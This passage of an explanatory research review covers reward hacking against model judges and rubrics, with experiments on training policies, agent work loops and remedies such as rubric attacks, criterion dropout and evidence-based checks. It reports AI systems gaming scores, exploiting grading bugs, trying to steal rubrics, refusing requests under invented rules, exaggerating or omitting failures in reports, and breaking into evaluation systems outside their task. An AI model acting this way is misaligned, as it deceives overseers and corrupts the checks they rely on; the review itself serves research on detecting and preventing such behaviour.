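The strategy also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 preferred this policy's outputs to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which put a small model ahead of several frontier ones. The policy scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. Another policy, trained with a judge that compares two answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. It added requirements that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's.

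The gold-standard score was not independent, because the judges had learned from the gold-standard judge. Those that copied its reasoning seem to have inherited its weaknesses, so a policy that learned to fool the copy could also fool the original. That would explain why the judges that learned to reason through reinforcement learning led to ordinary reward hacking that the gold-standard judge could detect. It wouldn't explain why GPT-4.1, a model from the same company, was fooled too, unless many models share the same weaknesses. The clearest lesson is that evaluation should include reading the outputs, which is how the researchers discovered that two judges had given high scores to refusals any user would have recognised as useless.

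### Research plans that experts preferred

Training against a weak judge doesn't always end badly. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to write research plans. Other models had extracted the research goals from published papers, along with ten criteria per goal for a good plan. One goal was to improve the documentation of software tools for language models, and one of its criteria required a method that runs without human intervention.

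The judge was a frozen copy of the policy from before training. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, argues that training a model on its own verdicts fails structurally when the judge has no reference answer. Here the judge had more information than the policy, because it saw the criteria, a reference solution from the paper, and seven general guidelines, such as avoiding vague proposals and unnecessary cost. It credited a criterion only if the relevant part of the plan broke none of the guidelines. Self-preference matters less here than in a comparison between models. GRPO compares plans from a single policy, so a bonus that all of them receive cancels out, though a blind spot that affects some plans more than others does not.

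Goel and colleagues also limited plans to 750 words because plans had kept getting longer in early runs. They then asked 25 machine-learning experts to compare the trained and untrained models' plans for 100 goals, with three experts per goal and 45 minutes for each comparison.

| Question to the experts | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| More useful overall | 70.0% |
| Better addresses the requirements | 77.1% |
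| More thorough investigation | 72.5% |
| Likely to lead to better results | 73.4% |
| Clearer to carry out | 43.7% |
| More feasible, with fewer unnecessary steps | 36.4% |

The average rating rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. This is the strongest evidence here that rubric training can work, because people made the judgments and the gain was clear. However, nobody carried out the plans, so the claim that they would produce better results is a prediction.

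The gains also held up with stronger judges. A panel of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet scored the trained models' plans 10% to 15% higher, in relative terms, than the untrained model's in the fields used for training. A model trained on medical papers improved by 15% on machine-learning goals, which suggests it had learned more than the details of one field. The panel is only a rough guide to individual plans, though, because its agreement with the experts was 0.297 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

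The gains ended earlier than the training judge's scores suggested. The researchers also scored the policy's plans with Claude 4 Sonnet, which did not supply the training reward. After about step 120, the training judge's scores kept rising, but Claude 4 Sonnet's began to diverge from them. The plans were accumulating superfluous detail that seemed to raise the weaker training judge's scores. The researchers therefore used the model from step 100, and the experts saw only that version.

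Even at step 100, one of the judge's weaknesses had affected the plans. The training judge rated the plans as more economical over the course of training, while Claude 4 Sonnet rated them as less economical. The experts agreed with Claude, considering the trained model's plans more feasible in only 36.4% of comparisons. The judge already had a guideline against unnecessary cost but couldn't apply it well enough to reward simple plans.

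### What a better judge changes

A stronger judge usually allows more real improvement before hacking sets in, as Liu and colleagues' larger ordinary judges did. Mahmoud and colleagues' stronger judge also kept the share of wrong new credits from rising. But a judge's size may matter less than the criteria and guidelines it applies. In smaller experiments, Goel and colleagues trained a 4B policy and had Claude 4 Sonnet check what share of the criteria its plans met. Replacing a 4B judge with a 30B one raised the share only from 21.7% to 23.3%, even though the run with the larger judge was also twice as long. The best setup with the 30B judge reached 29.7%, but the share fell to 20.9% without the goal-specific criteria and to 19.8% without the general guidelines.

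A judge also has to be accurate on the answers that training will produce, which may look very different from the answers developers tested it on. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) tried to use eight example notes to correct a judge of clinical notes before training. It compared examples from the original model with examples from a wider sampling method intended to reduce reward hacking. The reference score runs from 0 to 18.

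| Model | Reference score | Notes with three or more invented vital signs |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 12.36 | 0.81% |
| Trained with the uncorrected judge | 10.25 | 22.12% |
| Trained after correction on the original model's notes | 10.70 | 17.38% |
| Trained after correction on the wider sample | 12.62 | 0.19% |

Correcting the judge on the notes the model already wrote hardly helped, because training then moved the model towards notes with far more invented content. Correcting the judge on the wider sample prevented the damage, but the final model was only slightly better than the untrained one. These results come from one run with each kind of correction.

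*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) checked a judge on the policy's answers as they changed during training. The judge gives a probability that an answer is correct, adjusted to match how often the judge is right. Across 25,600 answers per run, the average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, and longer answers did not earn more. But the study's other judge, built on the same underlying model, undervalued correct answers about twice as much, so the comparison doesn't establish that more accurate probabilities prevented hacking. The check also relied on answer keys, which open-ended work doesn't have.

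Even a perfectly accurate judge cannot reward a quality that the reward leaves out. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) trained Llama and Qwen models to resist harmful requests, using a judge's estimate of safety as the reward. The models became much safer, but all 15 saved versions of the Llama model lost to the untrained one in a general test of helpfulness. When the researchers added a reward for helpfulness, the Llama model beat its untrained version, but the Qwen model still did not beat its own.

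## Does the same failure occur in a work loop without training?

A work loop searches for a high score as training does, but it changes the draft instead of the model's weights. In each round, the agent keeps what the judge rated well and revises what it criticised. If the judge rewards something other than quality, each revision can add more of it.

Suppose the judge rejects a report on the web server because it doesn't state the cause. The agent can search the logs for it or add that the evidence "is consistent with resource exhaustion". If the judge accepts those words, the loop ends with a higher score even though the diagnosis hasn't improved.

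Choosing among finished drafts can also inflate the score, even if the agent never reads the judge's comments. Suppose the judge's score is the draft's quality plus an unrelated error, and both follow a bell curve. The draft with the highest score then tends to be both good and lucky. On average,

$$\text{lead in quality}=\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}\times\text{lead in score}$$

where $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_e$ are the standard deviations of quality and error, and a lead is the distance from the average draft. If both standard deviations are 1 point, the best of 16 drafts scores about 2.5 points above average but is only about 1.25 points better.

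Selection still improves the work in this example, but by half as much as the score indicates. The chosen draft tends to be worse than average only if the judge's errors favour bad drafts strongly enough to outweigh its ability to recognise good ones.

A loop with a few rounds also tries far fewer drafts than training does. But an agent in a loop can read the judge's objections and learn exactly what it has to satisfy, whereas GRPO uses only a numerical score.

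### Essays that pleased only the judge

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) tested repeated revision on 23 human-written college application essays. One copy of a model commented on each essay and scored it from 1 to 10 for grammar, depth, detail, style and overall quality. Another copy rewrote the essay in response, and the two repeated this five times. The researchers ran the loop with GPT-3.5 and with GPT-4.

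They also recruited 23 people with a background in the humanities to grade the essays by the same rubric. Three people graded each version, and nobody saw two versions from the same sequence of revisions.

GPT-3.5 and the human graders gave the original essays similar scores. As the revisions continued, GPT-3.5's scores rose well above the human scores, and in the last round the human scores fell while GPT-3.5's stayed high. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar. For the other qualities, the human scores stopped improving after one round or later declined.

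The researchers then had GPT-3.5 grade each essay without the conversation that had produced it. These scores stayed close to the human ones, so the model could detect that the essays had improved less than its scores in the loop implied. Pan and colleagues suspect that the author and judge, being the same model, drift towards essays that both misjudge. This explanation doesn't fit the result well, since GPT-3.5 had the same weaknesses when it graded without the conversation. The judge may instead score a new version higher because the conversation shows the author following its advice.

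The effect also depended on how much of the conversation each copy saw. The judge inflated scores when it and the author both saw one earlier round, and more so when both saw three. When one saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap between the judge and the human graders was no longer statistically significant. This is hard to explain if the judge's own history is the whole cause, because then what the author saw shouldn't matter. With only 23 essays in each condition, a smaller gap could have gone undetected.

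GPT-4 inflated its scores less, and the human graders found that its essays improved in the later rounds. Both models are old, so the size of the effect is weak evidence of how large it would be in current agents. The result still supports starting the judge in a fresh context each round, which removes the history that seems to cause the inflation.

### The same agent with three ways to accept its work

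*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) tests whether a strong judge is enough on tasks where success isn't visible in the work itself. For example, people can't tell from a web page how many visitors will sign up, though they can grade an essay by reading it.

The agent could edit a website's landing page, signup steps and marketing text to attract more signups. A program simulated visitors and calculated their chance of signing up from four properties: whether the page had a clear signup button, the page's size, the number of signup steps and the length of the text. The program tested every version in a run on the same simulated visitors, so luck couldn't make a harmful change look useful.

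In each of six rounds, the agent proposed a change, and the loop either kept it or restored the previous version. The researchers compared three ways of making that decision, with three runs of each:

- Under the self-verdict, the loop kept any change that the agent had made and justified.
- Under the judge, a stronger model read the complete files, the changes and its own earlier verdicts. Its instructions made rejection the default and warned that decorative additions can hurt signups.
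- Under the independent measurement, the loop kept a change only if simulated signups rose.

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but signups fell or stayed the same in 56% of them. The table gives averages, and the site started with 33.3 signups.

| | Self-verdict | Judge | Independent measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes accepted per run | 6.0 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Useful changes accepted | 100% | 63% | 100% |
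| Other changes accepted | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| Accepted changes that didn't help | 56% | 44% | 0% |
| Highest signups reached | 95.0 | 100.0 | 113.0 |
| Signups at the end | 76.7 | 86.7 | 113.0 |

In one run under the self-verdict, the agent lost some of its early gains. In three rounds, it removed unnecessary steps, rewrote the landing page with a clear button and dropped a verification step, which raised signups from 33 to 104. It then added customer endorsements, an email field on the landing page and a quotation from a named customer. These changes were as plausible as the earlier ones, but signups fell after each, down to 91. The agent presented every change as an improvement.

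The judge accepted a styled banner with a list of benefits, which reduced signups by 23. It also rejected rewrites for possibly breaking links, although they would have added 15 and 16 signups. A web designer might have made the same decisions, because nothing in the files showed how the simulated visitors would respond.

The independent measurement has a perfect record by definition, because the rule accepts a change only when the measurement improves. The published rates imply that the judge accepted nine changes, four of them harmful (44%). It accepted about four of ten unhelpful changes and five of eight useful ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment therefore shows that a strong judge can make such errors, but it is too small to estimate how often.

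### When success is visible in the work

Park and Choi also gave the agent a task with five visible requirements: a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps, and between 40 and 80 words of text. The judge now accepted no unproductive changes. Under the self-verdict, half of the accepted changes were still unproductive, because the loop never compared the work with the requirements.

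The researchers conclude that the judge failed on the signup task because it lacked information, not ability. The comparison supports this, but the new task was also much easier, since counting five features takes less skill than predicting how visitors will behave. A closer test would keep the signup task and give the judge the simulator's formula. If the judge then made no errors, missing information would be the likely explanation.

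Evidence from programming also suggests that judges do well when given the relevant facts. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents easy opportunities to cheat, such as writing the expected test answers into the program or editing the test files. A model judge was highly effective at detecting the unambiguous cases, and hidden tests added little. This is consistent with the poor results of code reviewers in the BOBA study, because an edited test file is easier to recognise than an honest mistake in the logic.

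The independent measurement helped even when the agent learned almost nothing from it. In three further runs, Park and Choi told the agent only whether the loop had accepted its change, without any signup numbers. The site ended with an average of 110.0 signups (range 104 to 122), compared with 113.0 (range 92 to 130) when the agent saw the numbers. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from rejecting harmful changes, although three runs of each are too few to rule out a moderate benefit from the numbers.

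All these results come from a preliminary draft by two independent researchers, who tested one agent model and one judge model on two tasks. They also chose the formula for the simulated visitors. With different weights, endorsements could have raised signups, and the judge would have looked better. Park and Choi respond that real website experiments often surprise experts too, citing reports that around two-thirds of plausible ideas have no effect or do harm.

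The draft's main measure also differs from the one in the registered plan, which counted only accepted changes with exactly zero effect. All three arrangements have an error rate of zero by that definition. The new definition makes more sense because accepting a harmful change is worse than accepting a useless one, but switching to it reduces the value of having registered a plan. The draft also contradicts itself on whether the agent proposed fewer harmful changes under the independent measurement.

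A real case led Park and Choi to the experiment. An autonomous loop worked on a consumer web service for about six weeks and accepted all 57 rounds that it evaluated, while visits, signups and payments stayed flat or at zero. The loop's criterion was whether a round had produced a new way of analysing the problem, so even a report on the lack of progress could pass. A more accurate judge wouldn't have helped, because analysis was enough to meet the criterion.

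### Are outcome measures harder to game?

Measuring signups or payments directly is the obvious alternative for that service. The argument for outcome measures assumes that the agent can't change the measurement by describing its work, that the measurement tracks what people want, and that the result arrives in time to guide the work. If all three hold, the agent can't hide a lack of progress with a confident report, and the loop can reject harmful changes before they accumulate.

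#### Can the agent influence the measurement?

In Park and Choi's experiment, the simulator never read the agent's explanations, so the agent couldn't affect the result with persuasive writing, which had misled the judges of web agents. But an agent can also influence a measurement through its actions. For example, an agent with internet access that has to increase signups can fill in the signup form itself.

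Park and Choi prevented such actions by putting the agent and the simulator on separate networks. Before each run, they checked that the agent couldn't retrieve a secret string from the simulator's network. They acknowledge that other routes might remain, such as misleading file links in the shared folder. An agent that receives exact signup numbers might also work out the formula over a long run. Telling it only whether the loop accepted a change would slow this down, with little apparent harm to the results.

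Such precautions matter because agents sometimes attack systems outside their task. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that OpenAI models carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, after OpenAI asked them to solve a hacking challenge. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says the models were apparently trying to cheat on their assigned tests.

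The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports another case. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, accidentally gave a model an unsolvable task. The model ran code on an external service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The premise therefore has to cover actions as well as descriptions. The agent must have no way to alter the measurement except by improving the result.

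#### Does the measurement track what people want?

An outcome measure can be accurate and still reward the wrong thing. In one of Park and Choi's runs, the agent proposed removing email verification for new users. The change would have added 7 simulated signups, but the judge rejected it because many of the new accounts might be unverified. Park and Choi counted the rejection as a mistake, although many website owners would agree with the judge.

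The web server allows a similar shortcut. If an agent is judged by the number of outages in the next week, it can restart the server every night, which may stop the outages without fixing the fault. Counting outages over several months would be more likely to expose the problem, but the agent would have to wait much longer for the result.

A rule that accepts only immediate improvements can also block good work. Tidying the code may leave signups unchanged, and a redesign may lower them until the agent finishes all of it. Park and Choi suggest, but haven't tested, enforcing such a rule only after the outcome has been flat for some time, so that the agent has time for preparatory work.

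#### Does the result arrive in time?

The simulator gave an exact answer immediately, but real visitors arrive slowly, and how many sign up varies by chance. Suppose 5% of visitors sign up on the current page, and the agent proposes a change that would raise the true rate to 5.5%. The owner shows each version to 1,000 visitors and keeps the one with more signups. The owner would accept this good change only about 70% of the time. If the change instead lowered the rate to 4.5%, the owner would still accept it about 30% of the time.

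Those error rates aren't much better than the judge's. In Park and Choi's experiment, the judge accepted 63% of useful changes and 40% of the rest. With 10,000 visitors per version, the chance of a wrong decision falls to about 5% in either direction. But a site with 500 visitors a day would need 40 days for one round and about eight months for six rounds.

Noise also makes the selected result look better than it is, just as a judge's errors do. If an owner tests 16 versions and keeps the one with the most signups, some of its lead will probably be luck. With an outcome measure, more visitors reduce this error, whereas asking the same judge again doesn't remove a consistent preference for decorative pages.

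The premises can also conflict. The number of paying customers after three months may be closer to what the owner wants than the number of signups, but it takes longer to measure and includes fewer people. Developers therefore often have to choose between a quick measure that an agent can satisfy in unwanted ways and a better one that arrives too late to guide each revision.

### How often current agents game their scores

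An agent brings habits from its earlier training into a loop, even when its weights stay fixed. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, described models that exploited bugs in scoring code instead of solving the task, although they disavowed cheating when asked. Rogero reproduces METR's results for one task, on which the model gamed the score in 80% of runs with the original instructions. With each of four additions to the instructions, such as a request not to cheat, the rate was between 70% and 95%.

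Some more recent rates are also high. Rogero reports that METR found Claude Opus 4.6 trying to game an early version of the MirrorCode test in about 80% of its attempts at tasks, sometimes by trying to steal the grading rubric from the test software. Cursor used a model to examine 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on software problems and concluded that 63% of the successful solutions came from retrieving a known answer.

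Three larger comparisons show how much the rate varies with the model and the test. AISI looked for prohibited shortcuts in cybersecurity tasks. The security company Gray Swan tested models in 25 scenarios for its Frontier Hazard Tracker, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the results. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* describes CheatBench, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety built to measure shortcuts such as finding hidden answers or copying someone else's work.

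| Test | Lower rates | Higher rates |
|---|---|---|
| AISI (The Decoder) | Claude Mythos Preview 7.8%, Claude Opus 4.7 9.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol 12.6%, GPT-5.4 14.1% |
| Gray Swan (iAfrica) | GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%, Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 4.1% | Grok 4.7 50.9%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% |
| CheatBench (IT Brew) | Claude Opus 5.5 11%, Muse Spark 1.3 39% | Gemini and DeepSeek 75%, Grok 78% |

GPT-6.2 Astra gamed its score in less than 1% of Gray Swan's tests, while Gemini 3.8 Flash did so almost 80 times as often. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates. Such large differences suggest that greater ability doesn't inevitably lead to gaming. AISI similarly found no clear link between ability and cheating, and concluded that training methods have a substantial effect.

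Rogero finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models game their scores more. Two of the studies he cites found that they generally do, each with one family of models as an exception. A third, SpecBench, found that they do so less. But Park and Choi note that SpecBench's gap between visible and hidden test results grew steeply as tasks became longer, which matters for agents that work for hours.

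A low rate on one test may not carry over to another. Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 4.1% in Gray Swan's scenarios and 11% on CheatBench. Task difficulty can also matter. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks with opportunities for shortcuts, such as skipping a check or tampering with an evaluation function. According to Rogero, some models that didn't game the standard tasks did game harder versions.

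These percentages don't measure how often an agent fools a judge that applies a rubric. In AISI's tasks, the agent had to find a hidden string, so success didn't depend on anyone's opinion of its work. Researchers in these studies mostly used models to identify cheating rather than to judge the agent's work. AISI's figures are lower bounds because its monitoring model may have missed some cases. Cursor's 63% also depends on a model's verdict.

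Two studies in Rogero's report are more relevant to the problem of judges. OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research trained o3 with information about what users, developers and the grader preferred. When these preferences conflicted, o3 increasingly followed the grader as training progressed. The research organisation Transluce examined records of real coding sessions and found that agents often exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on their work. It rated nearly 2% of the sessions as severe.

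Exaggeration matters most when the judge depends on the agent's own report, and the low rate for GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't settle whether that model reports its work honestly. In its safety report, quoted by the AI blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI says the model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. The model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, so its test behaviour may be a less reliable guide to its behaviour elsewhere. If an agent leaves a failed check out of its report, a judge that reads only that report may pass the work, even though the agent hasn't exploited a bug in the scoring software.

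## Which remedies work, and on which part of the problem?

A remedy can change the criteria, the reward calculated from them, the evidence the judge examines, or what happens after someone catches a fault. Which of these needs to change depends on the problem, because rewording the rubric won't reveal a failed check that the agent left out of its report, and more evidence won't help a judge whose rubric doesn't require statements to be true.

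### Attacking a rubric before training

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for gaps in a rubric before a policy can exploit them. For example, if a user asks for the capital of France and the rubric only requires the answer to name Paris, an answer that places Paris in Asia gets full marks.

RubricArmor uses one language model in several roles. An attacker writes a complete answer meant to meet every criterion but fail the task, and describes the fault. A separate judge, GPT-4.1 mini, grades the answer. If the answer gets full marks, a quality judge that sees neither the criteria nor the scores decides whether the fault is real and serious. A repair step then revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision only if the attacker's answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds the other valid criteria intact. The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after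 three in a row without an accepted revision.

The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of paired answers in which one answer was known to be better. Rubrics written directly from the question ranked the pairs correctly 70.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 77.1% for RubricArmor. On one benchmark, the average rubric grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria, so the gain came mostly from better criteria. When the attacker only described possible faults instead of writing out the flawed answer, accuracy was 71.7%, little better than with no attack.

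In another experiment, which trained three small policies on 2,000 user queries, RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a judge compares answers with a reference model's, RubricArmor raised Qwen2.5-3B's win rate from 15.6% to 24.3%, while rubrics written directly from the question raised it to only 18.2%. The stronger Qwen3-4B started at 40.0% and reached 42.4% with RubricArmor and 41.7% with direct rubrics. These figures adjust for length, so padding is unlikely to explain the gains.

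The evidence that these rubrics resist reward hacking is indirect, because Yang and colleagues don't track a reference score during training. GPT-4.1 mini supplied the reward and the closely related GPT-4.1 graded the final policies, so exploiting a weakness that both judges share could look like progress.

The attacks require many model calls per question, but they run only once, before training. For more than half of the questions, they stopped after three rounds in a row without an accepted revision, and compute use flattened after the third round. The system therefore seems to have found nothing to repair in many rubrics. Those rubrics may have been sound, but the same model served as attacker, quality judge and rubric writer, so all three roles could have shared a blind spot.

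### Criteria against known tricks

Developers can also write criteria against tricks they have already seen models use. *AdvancedIF* (2025), a study of instruction following, did this when training Llama 4 Maverick. Without the extra criteria, the model tended to add artifacts or write overlong answers that misled the judge. Mahmoud and colleagues add that the tricks included long self-evaluations. The model's answers were more coherent and relevant when the criteria were included, but this comparison is qualitative, so it doesn't show how often they worked. Developers also have to write the criteria and keep them up to date.

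A list of known tricks covers new ones only if they share the features it describes. A rule against self-praise would catch "this answer is thorough", but it might miss the policy in Liu and colleagues' study that refused requests and cited an invented rule to justify it. Even a listed trick can keep working, as the invented-rule trick did after the researchers warned the judge about it.

A criterion that requires evidence covers more cases than one that bans certain wording. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a policy whose answers increasingly included claims of satisfying the rubric, even when the requested explanation was missing. After 600 steps, all eight answers in the group received full marks for 41.2% of the prompts.

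The researchers searched for such claims by keyword, then had a judge regrade the flagged answers and support its verdicts with quotations from them. The keyword search finds only phrases that someone anticipated. Requiring quotations also helps catch empty claims in unfamiliar wording, because they leave the judge with nothing to quote. But a quotation only shows that the answer makes a statement, which may be false.

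### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* leaves the wording alone and changes which criteria count towards the reward. Training works as follows:

1. For each question, the program removes a random share of the criteria but keeps at least three.
2. It scores all 16 of the policy's answers to that question on the remaining criteria.
3. GRPO compares the scores and updates the policy.
4. At the next training step, the program draws a new subset.

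All answers to a question must be scored on the same subset of criteria because GRPO compares them with one another. Otherwise, an answer scored on easy criteria could beat an equally good one scored on hard criteria.

This remedy scores answers on a random subset of the rubric's criteria at each training step. It is based on dropout, which switches off random units of a neural network during training so that the network can't rely on any one of them. A shortcut that satisfies a single criterion, such as a bulleted summary that looks "well organised", no longer earns a reward at every step. An answer that is better on many criteria still scores higher under most subsets.

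If $f$ is the share of criteria dropped, the average lead of an answer over its group shrinks by the same factor, $1-f$, for every answer. GRPO's standardisation removes that factor, which leaves the noise:

$$\text{variance of the lead}=f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_k^2$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $\delta_k$ is the difference between the answer's verdict on that criterion and the group average. An answer that leads by 4 points on one criterion has four times the variance of one that leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. Training therefore gets a noisier signal from single-criterion shortcuts. The researchers offer this as an intuition, since their experiments don't establish the mechanism.

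They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical or science questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. They then tested the trained models on questions and rubrics from other benchmarks, using a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much as GPT-4o mini. The table shows the 8B model's average scores between steps 400 and 600. The training judge's scores are the stronger judge's scores plus the published gap between the two.

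| Subject | Criteria dropped | Training judge | Stronger judge | Stronger judge's highest score at any step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 68.5% | 28.2% | 31.2% |
| Medicine | About 30% | 67.9% | 29.2% | 30.9% |
| Medicine | About 50% | 68.5% | 30.1% | 31.5% |
| Science | None | 87.6% | 50.4% | 67.5% |
| Science | About 30% | 86.7% | 56.8% | 69.4% |
| Science | About 50% | 86.9% | 57.4% | 69.8% |

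In science, dropping half the criteria raised scores from the stronger judge by 7 points but slightly lowered scores from the training judge. A developer who watched only the training judge's scores would have concluded that dropout did not help.

Dropout also reduced the decline without preventing it. Stopping the ordinary science run at its peak would have given a score of 67.5%, about 10 points above the late average with dropout. Choosing the peak in hindsight slightly inflates that figure, but stopping at the right time still seems to matter more than dropout. The self-internalization gap can help determine when to stop, and measuring it doesn't require a judge.

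#### Why 30% to 50%?

In medicine, the researchers tried five dropout rates. The stronger judge's late scores were 28.2% without dropout, 28.7% at a rate of 20%, 29.2% at 30%, 28.5% at 40%, 30.1% at 50% and 27.7% at 60%. At low rates, a shortcut is still rewarded most of the time. At 60%, according to the researchers, the remaining criteria no longer cover everything that makes an answer good. The noise in the formula is also greatest at 50%.

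The exact range is uncertain because the differences are small and almost every result comes from a single run. Two runs of the 4B medical model with 50% dropout scored 26.2% and 23.1%, compared with 23.2% without dropout. The 7-point gain in science is more convincing because it is more than twice the difference between those two runs.

A variant called Block Dropout removes similar criteria together. If two criteria are nearly identical and each has an independent 50% chance of removal, both disappear only 25% of the time. Otherwise, at least one remains and still rewards the shortcut. Removing them as a pair raises the chance that both disappear to 50%. The researchers report that Block Dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout, but the largest gain comes from the second pair of 4B medical runs. In the first pair, Block Dropout scored 1.1 points lower.

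#### What dropout cannot add

Dropout can't penalise a fault that no criterion mentions. Suppose the rubric for the web server question has five equally weighted criteria: the answer states the cause, gives sources, uses headings, includes a timeline and recommends a fix. Answer A meets all five as written, but the log file it cites doesn't exist. Answer B cites a real log and meets every criterion except headings.

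With the full rubric, A scores 5/5 and B scores 4/5. If the program drops two of the five criteria, ten subsets of three are possible. In the six that include headings, A scores 3/3 and B scores 2/3. In the other four, A and B tie. Dropout weakens the reward for headings, but B never beats A, because none of the ten subsets requires sources to exist. Someone has to write that criterion, or a system that updates the rubric during training has to detect the invented log.

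The advantage of dropout is that it requires changing only one line in the reward function and adds no judge calls. Scores on the training questions hardly changed. Developers who already plan to train against a long rubric lose little by trying it.

### Giving the judge evidence

In *Reward Engine*, Feng, Qi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a weekly report that states a completion rate of 92% when the source data gives 78%. A check that the file exists would pass this report, and a model judge might too. Their system, built at Huawei, ties each criterion to a procedure it can rerun, such as recalculating the rate from the data.

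First, three language models draft the requirements from the task and a few trial runs. The system then turns each requirement into a check. Some checks are code, and others find evidence and have a model judge it. Each check returns a verdict and a receipt, such as "expected 78%, observed 92%". The receipts show whether a failure is real or results from missing evidence or a broken check. If no check can measure a requirement, the system lists it separately as unknown, so it isn't dropped or counted as a pass.

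The system also tests the checks before the agent relies on them. It prepares correct examples, examples with deliberate errors, and near misses, and other models label them without seeing the check. It accepts a repair to a check only if it fixes a failure and breaks no case that the checks already handled correctly. The checks then stay fixed while the agent revises its work, so the agent's score can't rise just because the checks became easier.

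Feng and colleagues tested this on 50 office tasks from WorkBuddy Bench and 104 tasks from Claw-Eval, with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the agent. The benchmarks' own graders scored the results.

| | Ordinary run | With Reward Engine |
|---|---|---|
| WorkBuddy Bench, average score | 81.05 | 82.21 |
| WorkBuddy Bench, passed all three runs | 45.0% | 54.0% |
| Claw-Eval, average score | 89.44 | 91.47 |
| Claw-Eval, passed all three runs | 78.4% | 83.7% |

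Only the gain in average score on Claw-Eval is statistically clear. Even that gain may not come from the checks alone, because the system produces three candidates per round and makes many more model calls than an ordinary run. The researchers have no figure for the total cost and didn't compare the system with one that spends the same amount on extra attempts and an ordinary judge.

They also report that the checks agreed with the benchmark graders on 82.3% of candidate pairs on WorkBuddy Bench and 80.5% on Claw-Eval. But they count a pair as agreement unless the checks reverse the grader's order, so checks that tied every candidate would reach 100%.

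Reward Engine can still miss a requirement if none of the three models proposes it. Models also label its test cases, and nobody measured the accuracy of those labels, so a wrong label can keep a wrong check from being fixed. Feng and colleagues haven't used the system to train a policy.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) applies similar principles to training. It prioritises checks that a program can run and shows the model judge only the context that each criterion requires. For example, to check a figure in a table, the judge does not need to read the agent's claims about how careful it was. But hiding context can make judges miss more genuine successes, as happened when they could not see the web agents' reasoning.

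A committee of judges can't make up for missing evidence, because five judges that see only the same misleading report still can't check it against the source data.

### After someone catches a cheat

Catching a bad result doesn't stop it from influencing other agents that can still see it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round. Most ran on GPT-5.6 Luna.

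The target was a set of visible tests, not a rubric. One test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Agents were instructed not to write special code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. In the team experiments, agents could also open a shared record of their teammates' programs, usually with each program labelled as accepted or rejected.

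In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each program before it entered the record. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The next agent saw the cheat, nearly always labelled as rejected, and 59 of the 172 agents (34%) still cheated. The reviewer and the agents were the same model, so the agents cheated even though the model could recognise the cheat.

The 34% doesn't show how much cheating the rejected example caused, because Vaid describes no matched group that saw an empty record. In an earlier experiment, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything. The wording of the task had a large effect. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases after reading that code passing the visible tests is accepted, while team agents whose task lacked that sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

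Comparisons that changed only the label are more informative. When the record labelled a cheat as accepted, 96% of agents copied it. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the decision reduced this to 68%, so most agents still copied a method they could see worked.

Warnings helped more when they came before the cheat was labelled as accepted. After an honest agent warned the team in the chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if the record already labelled it as accepted. Vaid therefore recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and warning agents before work is accepted.

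Handing the work to a new agent seems to help too. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, although the new record was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Removing rejected cheats from the record might have a similar effect, but Vaid hasn't tested this.

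The results also depend on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time.

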